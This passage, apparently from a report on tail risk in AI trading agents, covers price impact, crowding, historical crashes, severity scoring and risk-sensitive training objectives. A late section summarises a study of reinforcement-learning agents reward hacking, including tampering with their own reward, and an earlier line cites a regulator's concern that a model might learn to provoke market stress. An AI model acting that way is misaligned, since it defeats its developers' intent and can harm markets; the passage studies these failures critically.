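If developers choose test scenarios only by how far the index falls, they will miss the straddle seller's losses in a sharp rally. If they keep adjusting a policy until it passes a fixed set of crashes, they are again choosing the best backtest, but on different data. A test on extreme paths measures how large the loss is when such a path occurs, but developers also need to know how probable these paths are to find the effect on average profit.

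#### What the simulator leaves out

All four methods can find only events that the simulator or the set of scenarios can produce. If a stock in the simulator can never fall by more than 20% in a day, *p* is zero for a 30% fall. In importance sampling, the developer can choose a *q* that includes such falls, but each will get a weight of zero and drop out of the average. Splitting has the same limit because it copies paths that the simulator has already generated. Uesato and colleagues deliberately restricted their search to situations from the distribution on which the agent had trained. Historical scenarios can include events that a simplified simulator cannot produce, but no fall larger than the largest that has already happened.

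## Why a real market loss can exceed anything in the training data

An agent's orders don't change the historical prices it trains on. It can sell a million shares in the middle of a crash, and the next price in the data is the same as if it had sold none. Many simulators work the same way. This is a fair approximation for a small account, but a large seller pushes the price down, and this *price impact* adds to its loss.

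The effect is strongest for agents that trade with borrowed money. A lender usually limits the size of a position relative to the borrower's own capital. If a loss takes the borrower over the limit, the lender makes a *margin call*, and the borrower has to add money or sell. The sales lower the price, which causes another loss and possibly another margin call.

### A margin call with price impact

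Suppose an agent has $20 million and borrows $80 million to buy 1 million shares at $100. The lender allows a position of up to five times the agent's capital. If the share price falls by 5%, the position is worth $95 million and the agent's capital falls to $15 million. The agent can now hold a position of only $75 million, so it has to sell $20 million of stock, or about 211,000 shares.

In a simulator without price impact, the agent sells at $95 and the episode ends with a loss of $5 million. Suppose instead that every 100,000 shares sold lower the price by $1. Selling the first 211,000 shares then lowers the price to about $92.90 and the agent's capital to $13.1 million. That puts the position over the limit again, so the agent has to sell about 84,000 more shares.

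To find where this stops, let *s* be the total number of shares sold, in millions, and λ the price fall in dollars per million shares sold. The agent sells gradually, so it receives 95 − λ*s*/2 per share on average, and the shares it keeps end up at 95 − λ*s*. Its remaining capital, in millions of dollars, is

$$E=15-\lambda s+\tfrac12\lambda s^2$$

The sales end when the position is back to five times the capital:

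$$(1-s)(95-\lambda s)=5E$$

| Price fall per 100,000 shares sold | Shares sold | Final price | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 211,000 | $95.00 | $5.0 million |
| $1.00 | 333,000 | $91.67 | $7.8 million |
| $2.50 | 800,000 | $75.00 | $17.0 million |
| $3.00 | 1,000,000 | $65.00 | $20.0 million |

In the last row, a 5% fall costs the agent all its capital. Without price impact, that would take a 20% fall.

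An objective that gives extra weight to large losses does not correct this error, because the agent receives a loss of only $5 million for the 5% fall. Developers can add price impact to a simulator, but they usually have to estimate it from ordinary trading days, and the impact tends to grow in a crisis as buyers withdraw. If the impact is $1 on ordinary days and three times as large in a crash, the simulated loss is $7.8 million and the real loss is $20 million. A policy that adds to losing positions is especially vulnerable, because its position is largest when the margin call comes.

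### Crowding

Other sellers can have the same effect. Suppose ten agents hold the position from the example in a deeper market, where selling 100,000 shares lowers the price by only $0.30. If one of them sold alone, it would lose $5.6 million. If all ten receive margin calls at once, the price falls by $3 for every 100,000 shares that each of them sells, and all ten lose everything. A simulator that models only one agent's impact, even perfectly, would still give a loss of $5.6 million.

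Traders call a position *crowded* when many of them hold it. The positions that learned policies take could easily become crowded, because developers who train on the same price history with similar rewards are searching for the same profitable patterns. In the hedging experiment by François and colleagues, for example, five agents with different risk settings probably all bought as many shares as they could.

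Still, similar training does not guarantee similar positions. Djomo Goimba trained one agent five times on the same data and got very different returns, so chance in training can lead to quite different trades. The overlap between competing firms' policies is unknown because the firms keep them private.

Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated what happens when many agents react alike in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. They asked three language models what they would do with 300 shares of a stock in various market conditions. They then put hundreds of agents with those responses into a simulated market for one stock. In this market, net selling lowers the price, and the price impact per share can grow up to fivefold as volatility rises. Other traders buy whenever the price is below the stock's true value of $100.

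In one test, a large outside seller causes a crash about as big as the May 2010 crash in US stocks. The table shows how much deeper the crash gets with agents that respond as DeepSeek's model did.

| Number of agents | Average deepest fall in price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% |
| 200 | 13.8% |
| 400 | 17.3% |
| 800 | 23.7% |

The DeepSeek agents tended to sell after a large price fall if their position was already losing money. Agents based on one of OpenAI's models did not react to price changes alone and left the crash unchanged. With 400 agents split among the three models, the fall was 12.8%, so some variety helped. The fall grew to 35.9% when the 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes.

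The largest crashes came from forced selling. Wang and Saxena gave the agents a *stop-loss*, a rule that sells a position once its loss reaches a set level, here 3%. This rule protects a single account but can be dangerous if everyone uses it. In 400 of 450 tests with the rule, the price fell by more than half, because each round of sales pushed other agents past their own limits.

These agents had not been trained on trading profit, so the simulation is evidence about the effect of identical reactions, whatever causes them, but not about how profit-trained policies would react. The size of the effect also depends on the market. In a version with twice as much buying from other traders, the outside seller alone caused a fall of 4.6%, and 400 agents deepened it to 8.6%.

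### Three losses by human-designed strategies

#### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a US hedge fund whose partners included well-known financial economists. It returned about 40% a year after fees in 1995 and 1996, and almost 20% in 1997. According to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999), the fund paid $2.7 billion back to its investors at the end of 1997, which left it with $4.8 billion, but it apparently kept its positions at the same size.

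On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and stopped payments on part of its debt. Investors around the world moved their money into safer assets, and LTCM lost money in many markets at once. Its capital fell from $4.1 billion at the end of July to $2.3 billion at the end of August. It then held more than $125 billion in assets, about 54 times its remaining capital. The same assets would have been 26 times the capital it had in January, so losses had doubled the fund's leverage without any new borrowing.

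LTCM could not easily sell its positions. In a few futures markets, it held well over 10% of all open contracts. Its trading partners demanded as much collateral as they could get, and many tried to value its positions at the prices a forced sale might bring. On September 23, fourteen firms agreed to invest about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The US General Accounting Office, in *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), puts the fund's loss at more than 90% of its capital.

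People designed LTCM's strategies, but two of the Working Group's findings also apply to learned policies. First, the fund's models underestimated both its risk and the effect of its own positions on markets. A policy trained on prices from 1995 to 1997, with no price impact simulated, would have underestimated both too. Second, managers who want the highest return on each dollar of capital have an incentive to borrow more, and nobody outside LTCM effectively limited how much it borrowed. An agent rewarded for average profit has a similar incentive. The case cannot show whether such an agent would have found LTCM's trades or held them through the summer of 1998.

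#### Quantitative funds, August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to trade stocks suffered their worst losses ever. The funds did not disclose their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys the stocks that did worst the day before and bets against those that did best.

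| Date | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| August 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| August 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| August 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The three-day loss of 6.85% was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's 2006 volatility. Its Sharpe ratio that year was 4.47 before trading costs. Over the whole week the strategy lost only 0.43%, so a backtest with weekly data would hardly show the event.

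Because the funds were leveraged, it mattered that the losses came before the rebound. A fund with positions worth five times its capital would have lost about 34% of its capital by Thursday night. It would have regained most of that on Friday if it had kept its positions, but only about half as much if it had cut them by half. Many of the affected funds reduced their positions during the week. According to press reports, some leading funds had lost between 5% and 30% for the month so far.

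Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to meet margin calls on unrelated mortgage investments. Those sales moved the prices of stocks that other funds also held, and those funds then sold too. The funds had become vulnerable as more money went into the same trades. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006, and funds used more leverage to keep their returns up.

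The explanation relies on indirect evidence, and the researchers called it tentative. Their later study, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007? Evidence from Factors and Transactions Data* (2011), supports it with transaction records. It finds that a short burst of selling occurred on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of August 6, and that market makers temporarily withdrew capital starting on August 8.

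People also designed these strategies, although they relied heavily on data and computers. The funds with the most similar methods probably lost the most, since they held the same stocks. This is the closest historical parallel to crowding among learned policies. It also illustrates the limits of testing on past crises, because the simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when LTCM was failing.

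#### Short-volatility products, February 5, 2018

The VIX index measures the volatility that S&P 500 option prices imply for the next month. Before February 2018, investors could buy exchange-traded products that gained when VIX futures fell. Like selling puts, holding these products paid off steadily in calm markets. Other products returned twice the daily change in VIX futures.

Both kinds have to buy futures when volatility rises. Suppose a product has assets *A* and promises *m* times the daily return *r* on the futures. At the end of the day its assets are *A*(1 + *mr*), so its position should be *mA*(1 + *mr*), but the position it already holds is worth *mA*(1 + *r*). It has to buy the difference:

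$$mA(1+mr)-mA(1+r)=m(m-1)\,A\,r$$

This equals 2*Ar* for both a doubling product (*m* = 2) and an inverse one (*m* = −1). An inverse product with $1 billion in assets would have to buy $400 million of futures after a 20% rise. Such purchases push futures prices up, which adds to the inverse product's loss and forces it to buy more.

On February 5, 2018, the S&P 500 fell by 4% and the VIX rose by 20 points, its largest daily rise since the crash of 1987. In *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), Sushko and Turner found that the VIX rose far more than the usual relationship between stock prices and volatility would predict. They attribute the spike largely to the internal dynamics of the options and VIX futures markets. In *Is the tail wagging the dog?* (2018), Maizels links part of it to the daily rebalancing of volatility-linked products and notes that volatility in interest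 rates and currencies moved much less. XIV, the best-known inverse product, lost more than 90% of its value, and its issuer, Credit Suisse, closed it.

The products followed a fixed formula that their issuers had published, so the episode involved no learning, but the products' own trades clearly added to their losses. A developer who tested a volatility-selling policy on a 4% fall in the index, using the historical relationship with the VIX, would have greatly underestimated the loss.

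### Losses by AI agents with real money

AI agents now trade real money on a considerable scale. Wang and Saxena cite the brokerage Robinhood's figure of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. Reliable results are much rarer. In a public contest in autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Two made money, and the other four lost between about 30% and 63%. These losses built up over roughly two weeks of leveraged trading, unlike the single large loss of a strategy that had earned steadily until then. The models were also general-purpose systems, not policies trained on profit.

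No one has publicly attributed a major tail loss to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. That is only weak evidence that such policies are safe. Outsiders cannot use the rule of three to bound the loss rate, because they do not know how many days learned policies have traded or with what positions. Firms also have little reason to publish the cause of a loss.

### Official assessments and a model of shared failures

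Financial authorities' warnings are judgments about what could happen, and most concern crowding. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, included correlated trading among the main AI-related risks in a November 2024 report. In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund expected AI to make markets more efficient but possibly more volatile under stress. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee added the concern that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank warned again in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

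Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put part of the concern into a mathematical model. They work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They consider many agents built on the same AI model. Agent *k*'s loss is

$$L_k=M B+\xi_k$$

where *B* is 1 if a fault in the shared model strikes and 0 otherwise, *M* is the damage from the fault, and ξ<sub>k</sub> is the agent's own independent loss, with mean μ. If the fault has probability *p*, no greater than 1 − α, the CVaR of the average loss per agent approaches

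$$\mu+\frac{M\,p}{1-\alpha}$$

as the number of agents grows. With μ = 0.15, *M* = 1, *p* = 0.03 and α = 0.95, the result is 0.75, compared with an average loss of 0.18. The fault strikes in 3% of cases, all of which are among the worst 5%, so adding agents cannot average it away. A simulation with up to 2,048 agents gave 0.752.

The simulation confirms the algebra, but Nagaraj and Lee chose its numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from a market. This part of the model also has no market price. The damage *M* is fixed in advance, whereas in the margin-call example it would grow with the number of agents forced to sell.

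In a second version, the agents share no model but copy one another, and they copy more under stress. With the chosen numbers, the 95% CVaR is 0.292 and the average loss is 0.173, so a rare large loss remains even if every firm uses a different AI model. This result assumes that copying increases under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models copied others less than financial professionals did. When instructed to maximize profit, however, the models began to copy when copying was profitable. No experiment has yet tested whether they copy more in a crisis.

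## Scoring failures by severity as well as frequency

A firm could compare two trading policies by counting each one's losing days. Suppose policy A loses 10 dollars on 5% of days and gains about 1.05 dollars on the others. Policy B holds the one-in-1,000 trade, which gains 1 dollar on most days and loses 500 on a bad one. A has 12 or 13 losing days in a typical year and B has one every four years, so by this count B is 50 times as safe.

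| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days with a loss | 5% | 0.1% |
| Loss on a bad day | 10 | 500 |
| Average profit per day | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Frequency times loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% CVaR | 10 | 9.02 |
| 99% CVaR | 10 | 49.10 |

Multiplying the frequency of a loss by its size does not distinguish the two policies. The 95% CVaR makes B look slightly safer, because the worst 5% of its days contain 49 small gains for every $500 loss. At the 99% level, B looks almost five times as risky as A. The ranking reverses at about 95.4%, so which policy looks safer depends on whether the level is set at 95% or 99%, both common in practice.

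B can empty a 400-dollar account in one day and has about a 10% chance of doing so within the first 100 days. A needs at least 40 losing days to lose 400 dollars, and it earns money in between. If the profits stay in the account, the chance that A ever empties it is less than one in a billion billion.

### Building a severity score

A severity score starts with a definition of failure. A fails 50 times as often as B if any losing day counts, but practically never fails in a single day if only a loss of at least 20% of capital counts. Developers should choose the definition before they see the results, or they may pick the one that makes their policy look best.

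The definition must also specify which losses count as a single failure. A doubling agent that loses ten bets in a row has had one failure costing 1,023 dollars, not ten failures. Rules on AI incidents often omit this. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested reporting criteria on ten incidents and variants of them. They found that California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, has no provision for combining related incidents, and that the EU AI Act has no working method for it. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance (DORA) do require firms to combine IT incidents that share a root cause.

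The next step is to divide the loss by the capital available to absorb it, because severity depends on the account as well as the policy. With 400 dollars of capital, A loses 2.5% of it on its bad day and B loses 125%. With 50,000 dollars, B loses 1%.

The result then determines the severity level. The limits in this example are arbitrary, but there is a reason to space them unevenly. An account that loses a share *s* of its capital needs a gain of *s*/(1 − *s*) to recover, and this gain, shown in the last column, grows faster than the loss.

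| Level | Loss as a share of capital | Gain needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Less than 1% | About 1% or less |
| 2, minor | 1% to 5% | 1% to 5.3% |
| 3, substantial | 5% to 20% | 5.3% to 25% |
| 4, severe | 20% to 100% | More than 25% |
| 5, catastrophic | 100% or more | Impossible without new money |

In the 400-dollar account, A's failures are at Level 2 and B's are at Level 5.

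A one-year backtest of A contains about 12 failures, enough to estimate their frequency at roughly 2% to 8% of days. A one-year backtest of B usually contains none, which by the rule of three shows only that the frequency is probably below 1.2% of days. B's average loss could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 6 dollars a day.

The final step is to report severity and frequency side by side, along with the source of the frequency estimate.

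| Policy | Severity | Frequency | Source of the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Level 2 (2.5% of capital) | 2% to 8% of days | Failures counted in the backtest |
| B | Level 5 (125% of capital) | Less than 1.2% of days | Upper bound, no failure in the backtest |

This resembles an older approach from safety engineering. As *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recounts, Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981 that a description of risk should contain a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

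It makes sense to combine the numbers only after this step, and how to combine them depends on the decision. An insurer that covers thousands of unrelated accounts can reasonably multiply frequency by loss. The owner of a single account may prefer a rule that forbids Level 5 failures above some very low frequency. But severity alone is not enough to choose a policy. Even a large, healthy company can go bankrupt, so an account with all its money in one company's shares also has a Level 5 exposure.

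### Stress loss instead of past losses

If B has traded for a year without a bad day, its largest past loss is zero. A score based on past losses would put B at Level 1 and A at Level 2. B's score would stay wrong until its first bad day, which could empty the account.

The alternative is to score the *stress loss*, the amount that the current positions would lose in an assumed extreme market move. If *V* is the value of the positions, *S* the stock price and σ the volatility implied by option prices, then

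$$\text{stress loss}=V(S,\sigma)-V(S',\sigma')$$

where *S′* and σ′ are the values after the assumed move. Someone who has sold an option owes its value to the buyer, so the stress loss for one short put is the rise in the put's price.

The standard Black-Scholes formula gives that price. With strike *K*, time to expiry *T* in years and no interest, it is

$$P=K\,N(-d_2)-S\,N(-d_1)$$

$$d_1=\frac{\ln(S/K)+\sigma^2T/2}{\sigma\sqrt{T}},\qquad d_2=d_1-\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

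where *N* is the cumulative normal distribution. For the earlier one-month put with a strike of 90 dollars, the premium of 1 dollar corresponds to a volatility of about 39% a year. The table revalues the put just after the sale.

| Stock price | Implied volatility | Value of the put | Seller's stress loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90 | 39% | 4.04 | 3.04 |
| 90 | 80% | 8.27 | 7.27 |
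| 70 | 80% | 21.28 | 20.28 |
| 50 | 80% | 40.03 | 39.03 |

If the stock ends the month at exactly 90 dollars, the seller pays nothing. But if it falls to 90 today and volatility doubles, the put costs 7.27 dollars more to buy back, and the broker may ask for that much more collateral. A calculation based only on the payout at expiry would leave this out.

Stress loss also rises as soon as the agent adds to its position. In a 400-dollar account, if the underlying price fell to 50 dollars, one sold put would lose about 10% of the capital, which is Level 3. Five puts would lose 49%, which is Level 4, and eleven would lose 107%, which is Level 5. In a calm month all three positions make money, and their past losses are identical.

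AI incident researchers face the same choice between actual and potential harm. In one case that Gomez and colleagues examined, a platform for AI agents left its database exposed. The actual harm was level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but it could have reached level 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the gap. An older severity scale in the AI Incident Database counts harm that "nearly occurred". By contrast, most reporting duties under the EU AI Act and SB 53 apply only after harm has occurred. A trading policy with a very large exposure and no losses would not meet that condition.

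Stress loss depends on the chosen scenario, so the same put loses 7 dollars in one row of the table and 39 in another. It also assumes that the agent's positions stay the same throughout the move. This understates the risk of a doubling agent, which has only 1 dollar at risk in its first round. For such a policy, the developer has to simulate its trades through the whole scenario and use the total loss. Even this figure is too low if the simulation ignores how the agent's own sales affect prices.

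### Multiplying ratings

Engineers have decades of experience with scores that combine severity and frequency. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team lists the ways in which a product or process can fail. It rates each one, typically from 1 to 10, for severity (*S*), for frequency of occurrence (*O*) and for how hard it is to detect (*D*). The traditional method multiplies them to get the *risk priority number*:

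$$\mathrm{RPN}=S\times O\times D$$

The trade publication Quality Digest compares two failures with the same occurrence rating. The first has a severity rating of 10 and a detection rating of 3, and the second has the reverse. Both score 240, but the first could kill a customer and the second would cause a minor annoyance. The traditional method partly addresses this with a separate rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needs attention, whatever its score.

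A 2019 handbook from the US and German car industries discourages using the risk priority number, according to OMG's *Use Action Priority Number instead of Risk Priority Number* (2021), a change request for a risk-modeling standard. The handbook instead recommends a table of action priorities in which severity counts most, followed by occurrence and then detection.

The detection rating can improve or distort a trading firm's ranking of failures. Suppose a team rates A at *S* = 3, *O* = 8 and *D* = 2, and B at *S* = 10, *O* = 2 and *D* = 9, because backtests rarely show B's loss. A scores 48 and B scores 180, which ranks them sensibly. The firm then installs an alarm that reports every loss immediately, and the team lowers both detection ratings to 1. A now scores 24 and B scores 20, so B looks safer, although the alarm does not reduce the 500-dollar loss. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with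 Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, makes the same objection to FMEA in general, that detecting a hazard does not make it less severe.

Some AI developers also multiply ratings in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a score from 1 to 64. That maximum suggests that each factor runs from 1 to 4, in which case a hazard with the highest severity could score as low as 4 if it is rare and easy to observe.

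Severity ratings also pose a mathematical problem because they are *ordinal*, meaning the numbers give an order but not a distance. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper points out that multiplication has no defined meaning for such numbers.

A different numbering can therefore change the ranking. If A has severity 2 and frequency 5, and B has severity 5 and frequency 2, both score 10. Krisper lists several ways to number the same five labels, including 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the team uses these numbers for severity, A still scores 10 but B scores 32, although neither policy has changed.

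### Risk matrices

A *risk matrix* avoids explicit multiplication. It is a grid of frequency categories against severity categories, with a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Cox (2008) argues in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of random pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Very different risks can get the same rating, a problem he calls *range compression*. If severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones frequent, the ratings can be worse than random.

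Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain how this last result comes about. In Cox's example, frequency falls as severity rises:

$$\text{frequency}=z-\text{severity}$$

Suppose *z* is 0.75 and the matrix counts any value above 0.5 as high. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is rated medium because only its severity is high, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.035. A hazard with 0.375 for both is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. With this *z* and threshold, every hazard rated medium has a lower risk than every hazard rated low.

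Vatanpour and colleagues then looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infection hazards from blood transfusions. The more severe hazards were much rarer (rank correlation −0.81). They found strong range compression, with risks that differed by a factor of up to 1,000 all rated low. But the matrix put risks in the wrong order only after they added artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that a matrix can inform decisions but should not drive them.

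The argument about wrong orderings assumes that frequency times severity is the correct measure of risk. Krisper uses the same measure in an example about fuel leaks, taken from Cox. A US military standard rates a leak of ten pounds once a week as a higher risk than a leak of one ounce five times an hour, although the second adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. The total is a sensible measure for spilled fuel, but trading losses add up only as long as the account can keep trading. A and B have the same frequency times loss, so by this measure a matrix that rates B as riskier is wrong, even though B is riskier for the owner of a 400-dollar account.

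Under either standard, a single severity level can cover losses of very different sizes. B would stay at Level 5 if its loss were 5,000 dollars instead of 500, so a firm should report the dollar loss alongside the level.

### Frequency-and-severity models

Banks and insurers can avoid ratings by modeling frequency and severity as separate probability distributions. In banking, the main use is for *operational risk*, the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The model draws a random number of failures *N* for the year, draws a loss *X* for each failure, and adds them up:

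$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}X_i$$

If failures are independent and happen λ times a year on average, *N* follows a Poisson distribution and

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X],\qquad \mathrm{Var}[L]=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]$$

Frequency and severity affect the average equally, but the variance depends on the square of the loss. The table applies the model to the bad days of policies A and B over 250 trading days and excludes gains on other days. It assumes that the owner adds money whenever the account runs out.

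| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per year | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| Average annual loss | 125 | 125 |
| Standard deviation of the annual loss | 35 | 250 |
| 99.9% VaR of the annual loss | 250 | 1,500 |

The Basel II rules set the 99.9% level over one year for banks that used their own operational-risk models. By that standard, B needs six times as much capital as A.

An error in estimating severity can change the VaR more than a proportionally equal error in estimating frequency. If B's bad day comes twice as often, the 99.9% VaR rises by a third, to 2,000 dollars. If the loss on a bad day is twice as large, the VaR doubles to 3,000 dollars. A firm can partly calculate severity from its current positions, and for rare failures it may gain more from improving that estimate than from improving its estimate of frequency.

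The model still needs data. Gomez and colleagues note that Basel II treats near misses as useful information for managing risk. They also argue that firms must agree on categories of events and report them consistently before they can monitor losses against a tolerance. Firms would need the same kind of agreement to pool data on failures of learned trading policies.

### Severity scales for AI incidents

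Most severity scales for AI incidents cover many kinds of harm, with financial loss as one of them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in ten categories of harm. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker now covers 1,600 reported incidents. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 types of AI risk on a similar scale, with these ranges for financial loss:

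| Level | Financial loss |
|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Less than $10,000 |
| 2, minor | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | $100 billion or more |

These levels measure harm in dollars, regardless of anyone's capital. B's loss of $500 is negligible on this scale even if it ruins B's owner. LTCM lost more than 90% of its capital, over $4 billion, and that loss is only at level 4. A large trading firm has reason to report both absolute and relative losses, since an absolute scale is useful for judging harm to society and a relative one for judging the danger to an account or firm.

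A loss of $50 billion fits none of the survey's severity levels. The threshold for catastrophic losses was originally $10 billion, but people who tested the survey found this too low compared with the other levels. The researchers raised it to $100 billion and accepted the gap, because an extra level would have made the survey harder to answer.

Other researchers have set different boundaries between severity levels. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has six levels, with upper limits calculated by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers. Before rounding, the first three limits are 21, 714 and 39,270 deaths, with equivalent amounts for other kinds of harm. The paper lists a $20 million theft as an example of the lowest level. The same theft would be at the third of five levels on the scale of Saeri and colleagues.

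Legal thresholds vary too. One test under SB 53 is property damage of more than $1 billion, while DORA's criteria include a financial impact above 100,000 euros. These laws have different purposes, but if a firm borrowed its definition of a serious failure from one of them, its results would depend heavily on which it chose.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) scores AI agents under attack by what their harmful actions do, without using amounts of money. A reversible action that affects only the user is at level 2, an irreversible one is at level 3, and an action that affects someone else is at level 4. The overall score is the highest level the agent reaches, so harmless actions cannot lower the score for a serious one. A trading score needs this feature, but it also needs amounts, because this scale would probably put both losing 1 dollar of the user's money and losing all 400 at level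 3.

Raters may also disagree about an incident's severity level. The tracker uses a language model to assign levels. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, reports from spot checks that about 20% of incidents may be rated one or two levels away from a human's rating. These differences were more common for harms that are hard to measure than for quantifiable ones such as financial loss. In a related task, Wang and Saxena rated the robustness and security of 15 published trading-agent designs, and a language model given the same task disagreed with 53% of their individual ratings.

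Arbitrary severity levels do less damage if they aren't treated as numbers. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyzes 1,498 incidents by counting how many are at each level, without assuming that the levels are equally spaced. A trading firm can do the same by reporting the number of failures at each level instead of an average severity.

### Severity grades for reward hacking

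*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) grades cases of reward hacking by severity. It uses 15,247 training episodes from five learning algorithms in 15 environments. Three experts checked 2,156 of these episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3%, or about 459. Of those cases, 82% had low or medium severity and fewer than 4%, or at most 18, were critical.

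The environments were Atari games, simulated robots, grid mazes and three tasks designed to provoke reward hacking. None involved trading, so the results do not show how often a trading policy would exploit its reward or how large the resulting losses would be.

Shihab and colleagues also do not explain how the experts assigned the severity grades. They give typical ranges for types of hacking, such as low to high for an agent that follows the letter of its reward but not the intent, and high to critical for one that tampers with the reward itself, but no criteria for telling a medium case from a high one. They report strong agreement among the experts' annotations (a kappa of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement), but no separate figure for severity. In one place, they also describe the same 2,156 episodes as free of hacking, which contradicts the 21.3%. The severity figures are best treated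 as rough.

Even with better grades, we could not tell from these shares which cases did the most damage. If a critical case did 100 times as much damage as a low or medium one, critical cases making up 4% of the total would together do about five times as much damage as the 82% with low or medium severity.

The study's main result on prevention has the same problem. A combination of methods reduced the frequency of hacking by up to 54.6%, but the paper does not break this reduction down by severity. Low and medium cases made up 82% of the total, so the methods could have achieved the whole reduction without preventing any critical cases. A report on a new method for training trading policies should include the change in stress loss as well as the change in the number of failures.

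### Frequencies of unseen events

Assessors often rely on judgment to estimate the frequency of a failure that has never happened. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), they assign a likelihood score based on the available evidence and their professional experience, not a statistical model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that asking experts may be necessary for rare, severe risks with little or no data, but that researchers have not examined the limits of this approach well enough for advanced AI.

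Such estimates can look more precise than they are. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the experts' average estimate was a 21.5% chance (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%) of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years if organizations and governments continue their existing practices. The interval reflects uncertainty in the panel's average opinion, and the true probability could lie well outside it. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

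A developer can reduce the dependence on a guess by calculating how frequent the failure would have to be to change the decision. Policy B breaks even if the probability *p* of a bad day satisfies

$$(1-p)\times1=500\,p\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{1}{501}$$

This is about one bad day in two trading years. The developer no longer needs an exact frequency and only has to judge whether such a loss is likely to happen more or less often than that. The limit should be much stricter for a $400 account, which one bad day would empty.

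## Training objectives that give weight to the tail

Developers can change the training objective so that one large loss counts for more than many small losses with the same total. The trade that usually gains 1 dollar but loses 500 dollars one time in 1,000 is a useful test of each change, because an agent trained on average profit would hold as much of it as possible.

### Variance penalties

The simplest change subtracts a multiple of the variance:

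$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[G]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[G]$$

Here *G* is the total reward of an episode and λ sets how strongly the agent avoids risk. With *k* units of the trade, the average profit is 0.499*k* and the variance is 250.75*k*². Profit grows in proportion to the position and the penalty grows with its square, so there is a best size:

$$k^*=\frac{0.499}{2\lambda\times250.75}$$

With λ = 0.001, the agent holds about one unit.

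The policy-gradient rule needs only one change. Instead of *G*, each episode contributes

$$G-\lambda\,(G^2-2\bar G\,G)$$

where *Ḡ* is the current average of *G*. In one-day episodes with one unit, a 500-dollar loss then counts as about 750. With ten units, a 5,000-dollar loss counts as about 30,000, so the push against the trade grows much faster than the position.

Like the Sharpe ratio, the penalty counts large gains as heavily as large losses and depends entirely on the variance in the data. If the bad day is missing from the data and ordinary profits have a standard deviation of 1 dollar, the same formula with the same λ gives 500 units instead of one.

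*Autonomous AI Agents for Option Hedging* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts QLBS, an earlier hedging method that subtracts the variance of the hedging portfolio's value at each remaining date. The paper replaces the variance with the standard deviation to make training more stable. For an agent that chooses its own position size *k*, this change would remove the limit on size, because profit and standard deviation both grow in proportion to *k*. The agent would reject the one-in-1,000 trade if λ were above about 0.032 and otherwise take as much of it as it could. A hedging agent is less exposed to this problem because the option it has sold has a fixed size.

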